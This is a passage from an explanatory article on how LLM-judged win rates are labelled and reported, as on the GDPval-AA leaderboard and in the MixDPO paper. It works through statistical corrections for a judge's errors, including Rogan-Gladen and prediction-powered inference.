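| Opponent | A professional's work | Other models' work |
| Result | A percentage of comparisons | An Elo rating |

Artificial Analysis doesn't explicitly say in its methodology that the judges on this panel are models, but the panels it describes in detail on the same page are made up of models, and the original single judge was also a model.

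The leaderboard's description is easier to misread. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* introduces the ratings as the product of "blind pairwise comparisons". Patwardhan and colleagues called theirs "blinded expert pairwise comparisons", so a reader who knows the original could easily assume that experts also made the leaderboard's comparisons.

Claude Opus 5.5 leads that table with a rating of 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has an interval of about 25 points either way, so the order of the three is uncertain. The scale fixes another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600, so a high rating means the judges preferred a model's work to other models' work. It does not directly measure how that work compares with a professional's.

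Even "judge panel" can mean different things. For AA-Briefcase, a different benchmark, Artificial Analysis names a panel of three models to compare analysis and presentation, but only one model drawn from the panel decides each comparison. For a medical benchmark, the majority of three judges decides. Both methods spread any favouritism across different judges, but a majority vote can also overrule a single judge's mistake.

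### An AlpacaEval win rate as "alignment performance"

Some papers name a win rate after the quality they hope it measures rather than after the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 is an automatic evaluation in which GPT-4-Turbo chooses between two responses. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) use its win rate in *MixDPO* to measure what they call "overall alignment performance".

MixDPO is a version of DPO that allows for some preferences being stronger than others. The abstract reports that it improves "aggregate alignment performance" by 11.2 points on one model, but doesn't mention that GPT-4-Turbo judged the responses. The paper names the judge in its methods, and its limitations section says that GPT-4-Turbo evaluated the responses instead of people.

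Imai and colleagues defend the measure by citing earlier work in which AlpacaEval win rates correlated strongly with human judgements. But they applied it to prompts from their own datasets and against their own baseline, so the earlier correlation doesn't mean that people would also see an 11-point improvement.

The result also varies a lot between datasets. The 11.2 points come from PRISM, a dataset designed to capture differences in people's values. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, the same version of MixDPO scored 11.1 points *below* ordinary DPO with the same base model. A second version did better than DPO on both datasets, though by smaller margins. The numbers depend on the method, the prompts and the judge together, although "alignment performance" sounds like a property of the method.

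Imai and colleagues also report a measure that does use human labels. It records how much more probability a trained model assigns to the response a person preferred than to the one they rejected. This is useful evidence that the model learned the labels, but nobody compared the new responses the model wrote.

### What follows from a wrong label

The most direct consequence is that a developer who treats an LLM judge's verdicts as human preferences, and trains a reward model on them, may get a model that has learned the judge's preferences instead of people's. Du, Zhang and colleagues show mathematically in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) that this can happen even after the developer has calibrated the judge against human judgements.

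Their argument concerns methods that choose the most informative comparisons to label. Suppose a judge overrates long answers to coding questions and underrates long answers to everyday questions by the same amount. In an even mix of the two, the errors roughly cancel. If the method selects mostly coding questions, the errors no longer cancel, and the reward model learns to value length more than people do.

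Du and colleagues designed a method that accounts for this when choosing comparisons. On Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, it reduced their estimate of the resulting policy's shortfall by 29.1%, compared with a similar method that ignored the overlap between judge bias and human preference. The mechanism is therefore documented in theory and in experiments with existing data, but the experiments don't measure how often deployed models have learned a wrong target this way.

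The public may also read a leaderboard as a record of human approval. A company could announce that its model "ranks first on real-world work", and a buyer might assume that professionals had chosen its outputs over those of other models. The ambiguous wording around GDPval-AA makes this plausible, but it doesn't show that buyers have been misled.

Someone who reads that a method raises "alignment performance" may also conclude, without human evidence, that it makes a model more honest or less harmful. In *MixDPO*, the figure means that GPT-4-Turbo preferred more of its responses. Imai and colleagues do not claim that it establishes safety, but the word "alignment" often includes safety, and a later summary might not mention that GPT-4-Turbo was the judge.

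Several papers use such labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that researchers routinely treat uncorrected judge scores as estimates of a model's quality, without giving confidence intervals.

In a subtler example, Li and colleagues define the "true" preference for a pair of answers as the probability that a randomly chosen human annotator would prefer one to the other. In most of their experiments, however, the votes come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they asked to adopt different personas. They explain that few datasets have enough human votes per pair.

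The paper's best version of Gemma 2, a small open model, agreed with the majority of Gemini's votes on 87% of pairs. On a separate dataset with human annotators, a version of the same model agreed with people on 73%. The datasets differ, so the change of judge may not explain the whole gap. Still, the 87% measures agreement with Gemini, and it would be wrong to report it as agreement with people.

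These examples show that the labels recur. Researchers may have picked them up from one another's papers, but they could easily have arrived at the same shorthand independently.

### Names and reporting fields

The simplest remedy is to name the source of the verdicts in the metric, as in "fewest-steps win rate", "GPT-4-Turbo-judged win rate" or "expert preference win rate". Readers can then still see the source when someone copies a single row from a table. Artificial Analysis does something similar for a video benchmark, whose entry reads "Pairwise Elo from a Gemini 4 Argon judge".

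A win rate's name should also show whether it includes ties if they change the result much. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lets readers of its GDPval page switch between a win rate and a "wins-plus-ties" figure.

The remaining details fit in a short table. Here it is for GDPval's headline result.

| Field | What to state | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Source of verdicts | A rule, a named model or people | Experts in the task's occupation |
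| Rule or question | The exact rule, prompt or instruction | Rank unlabelled pieces of work |
| Opponent | The system or person on the other side | A professional's work |
| Ties | Dropped, halved or added to wins | Added to the model's wins |
| Decoding | Temperature, reasoning settings and outputs per task | Three outputs per task |
| Raters | Their number, background and what they could see | Three graders per output |
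| Sample size | The number of tasks as well as verdicts | 1,980 comparisons on 220 tasks |

The field for raters should also mention any limits on blinding. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from filenames, but the style of the work could still reveal which model produced it. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

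When an evaluator has more than one kind of verdict on the same pairs, it is best to report them side by side. Atreya and colleagues similarly collected both a progress score and a preference for each pair of robot runs. A table might show that agent A wins 70% of comparisons by the fewest-steps rule, 60% according to a model judge and 45% according to people. Averaging the three would hide the most useful information, which is that people disagree with the rule and the model judge about the winner.

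### Correcting for a judge's errors

Clear labels don't make a judge more accurate, but an evaluator with some human verdicts can estimate how the judge's errors affect the win rate. The usual correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate a disease's prevalence from the results of an imperfect test.

Let *p* be the share of pairs on which people prefer A, and *q* the share on which the judge picks A. Assume for now that there are no ties. The judge's accuracy has two parts.

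- Sensitivity is the share of the pairs where people prefer A on which the judge also picks A.
- Specificity is the share of the pairs where people prefer B on which the judge also picks B.

The judge picks A correctly on some pairs and wrongly on others. Adding the two gives

$$q = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - p)$$

Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms that contain *p* gives

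$$q = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)\,p + 1 - \text{specificity}$$

and solving for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for judges that mark single answers as correct or incorrect. The formula also works for pairs, with "people prefer A" in place of "the answer is correct".

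*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the problem with a judge that has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Suppose this judge picks A on 60% of pairs. The corrected figure is

$$p = \frac{0.60 + 0.70 - 1}{0.90 + 0.70 - 1} = \frac{0.30}{0.60} = 50\%$$

A's apparent lead comes entirely from the judge's errors. If the judge had picked A on 66% of pairs, the corrected figure would be 60%. At 75%, the figure would need no correction, because the judge's errors in each direction would cancel.

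The correction is only as accurate as the two error rates, which the evaluator has to estimate from pairs that people have also judged. If the specificity of 70% comes from 50 pairs on which people preferred B, its 95% interval is roughly 57% to 83%. The corrected win rate in the first example would be 40% with a specificity of 60% and 57% with a specificity of 80%, so reporting only the corrected rate of 50% would hide most of the uncertainty.

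The problem grows as the judge gets worse. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* requires that sensitivity and specificity not add up to 1, because the correction formula would then divide by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that the variance of the correction grows with the inverse square of the denominator. If the denominator falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the variance becomes 36 times as large, other things being equal.

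Even a careful judge can reach that point. Suppose that on every pair, 60% of people prefer A, and the judge always picks A. It agrees with the majority every time, but its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 0%, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. No formula can recover the 40% who disagreed, because the judge's verdicts contain no information about them. Li and colleagues raise the same concern about judges that give one verdict per pair, and train theirs to estimate the share of people on each side instead.

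The correction also fails if the error rates come from different kinds of comparison. Suppose an evaluator measures a judge's errors on ten models and applies the average to an eleventh from the judge's own family. If the judge favours that family, the eleventh model's corrected win rate will still be too high. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* distinguishes this shared calibration from calibration specific to each model, which needs more human verdicts but can detect favouritism towards one model.

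If the corrected win rate is below 0% or above 100%, chance or the wrong error rates must have affected the calculation. This would happen if the judge in the example picked A on only 25% of pairs, which would give a corrected win rate of −8%. Ties need a longer version of the formula with an error rate for each combination of verdicts, because a judge may declare a tie where people see a winner.

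The same arithmetic could correct a fixed rule, such as Diaz's, if people judged a sample of the same runs. The result would estimate their preferences and have all the limits of human preferences, so it wouldn't show whether the preferred answer was true.

### Using a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine many cheap verdicts with a few human ones. It doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity. Instead, people judge a random sample of the pairs, and the evaluator uses the judge's verdicts on the rest to refine the result:

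$$\hat{p} = H + \lambda\,(J_{\text{rest}} - J_{\text{sample}})$$

Here *H* is A's win rate according to people on the sample, and the two *J*s are its win rates according to the judge, one on the remaining pairs and one on the sample. The weight λ, which is 1 in the basic method, controls how much the judge counts.

Suppose people prefer A on 55% of 200 sampled pairs. The judge picks A on 63% of the same pairs and on 62% of another 2,000. This difference suggests that the sample slightly favoured A, so the estimate is 55 + (62 − 63), or 54%. The subtraction removes the judge's bias of about eight points towards A.

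Whether the judge makes the estimate more precise depends on how often it disagrees with people about individual pairs.

| Method | Pairs in the sample on which judge and people differ | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | – | ±6.9 points |
| Basic method, better judge | 28 of 200 | ±5.5 points |
| Basic method, worse judge | 48 of 200 | ±7.0 points |

The better judge makes the 200 human verdicts about as informative as 315 would be without a judge, but the evaluator would do slightly better to ignore the worse judge.

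A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by choosing λ from the data, so that a poor judge gets little weight. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* cites simulations in which PPI++ outperformed the Rogan–Gladen correction most when the judge was poor. This is expected because a poor judge makes the denominator in the Rogan–Gladen formula small but only lowers the weight in PPI++.

Neither method makes a mediocre judge a substitute for people. Suppose each system wins half of the pairs, there are no ties, and the judge agrees with people on 66% of them. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, weighted optimally, 200 human verdicts would give an estimate only as precise as about 223 human verdicts would alone. At 90% agreement, the equivalent would be about 556. Expert grading is expensive, so any saving is attractive, but an evaluator should check how large the saving is before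 paying for thousands of model verdicts.

The human sample must be drawn at random from the comparisons that the win rate describes. If people judge only the short answers because those are quicker to read, the adjustment will be wrong for the long ones. When the evaluator compares several models, each comparison needs enough human verdicts of its own, because error rates shared across comparisons can mislead.

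### A results sentence rewritten

The abstract of *MixDPO* says that the method "improves aggregate alignment performance (+11.2 points on Pythia-2.8B)". An accurate version is longer, but it fits in one sentence:

GPT-4-Turbo, not people, judged the responses to 425 held-out PRISM prompts. With Pythia-2.8B as the base model, the Gamma version of MixDPO had a win rate of 62.3% against a supervised fine-tuned baseline, compared with 51.1% for standard DPO.
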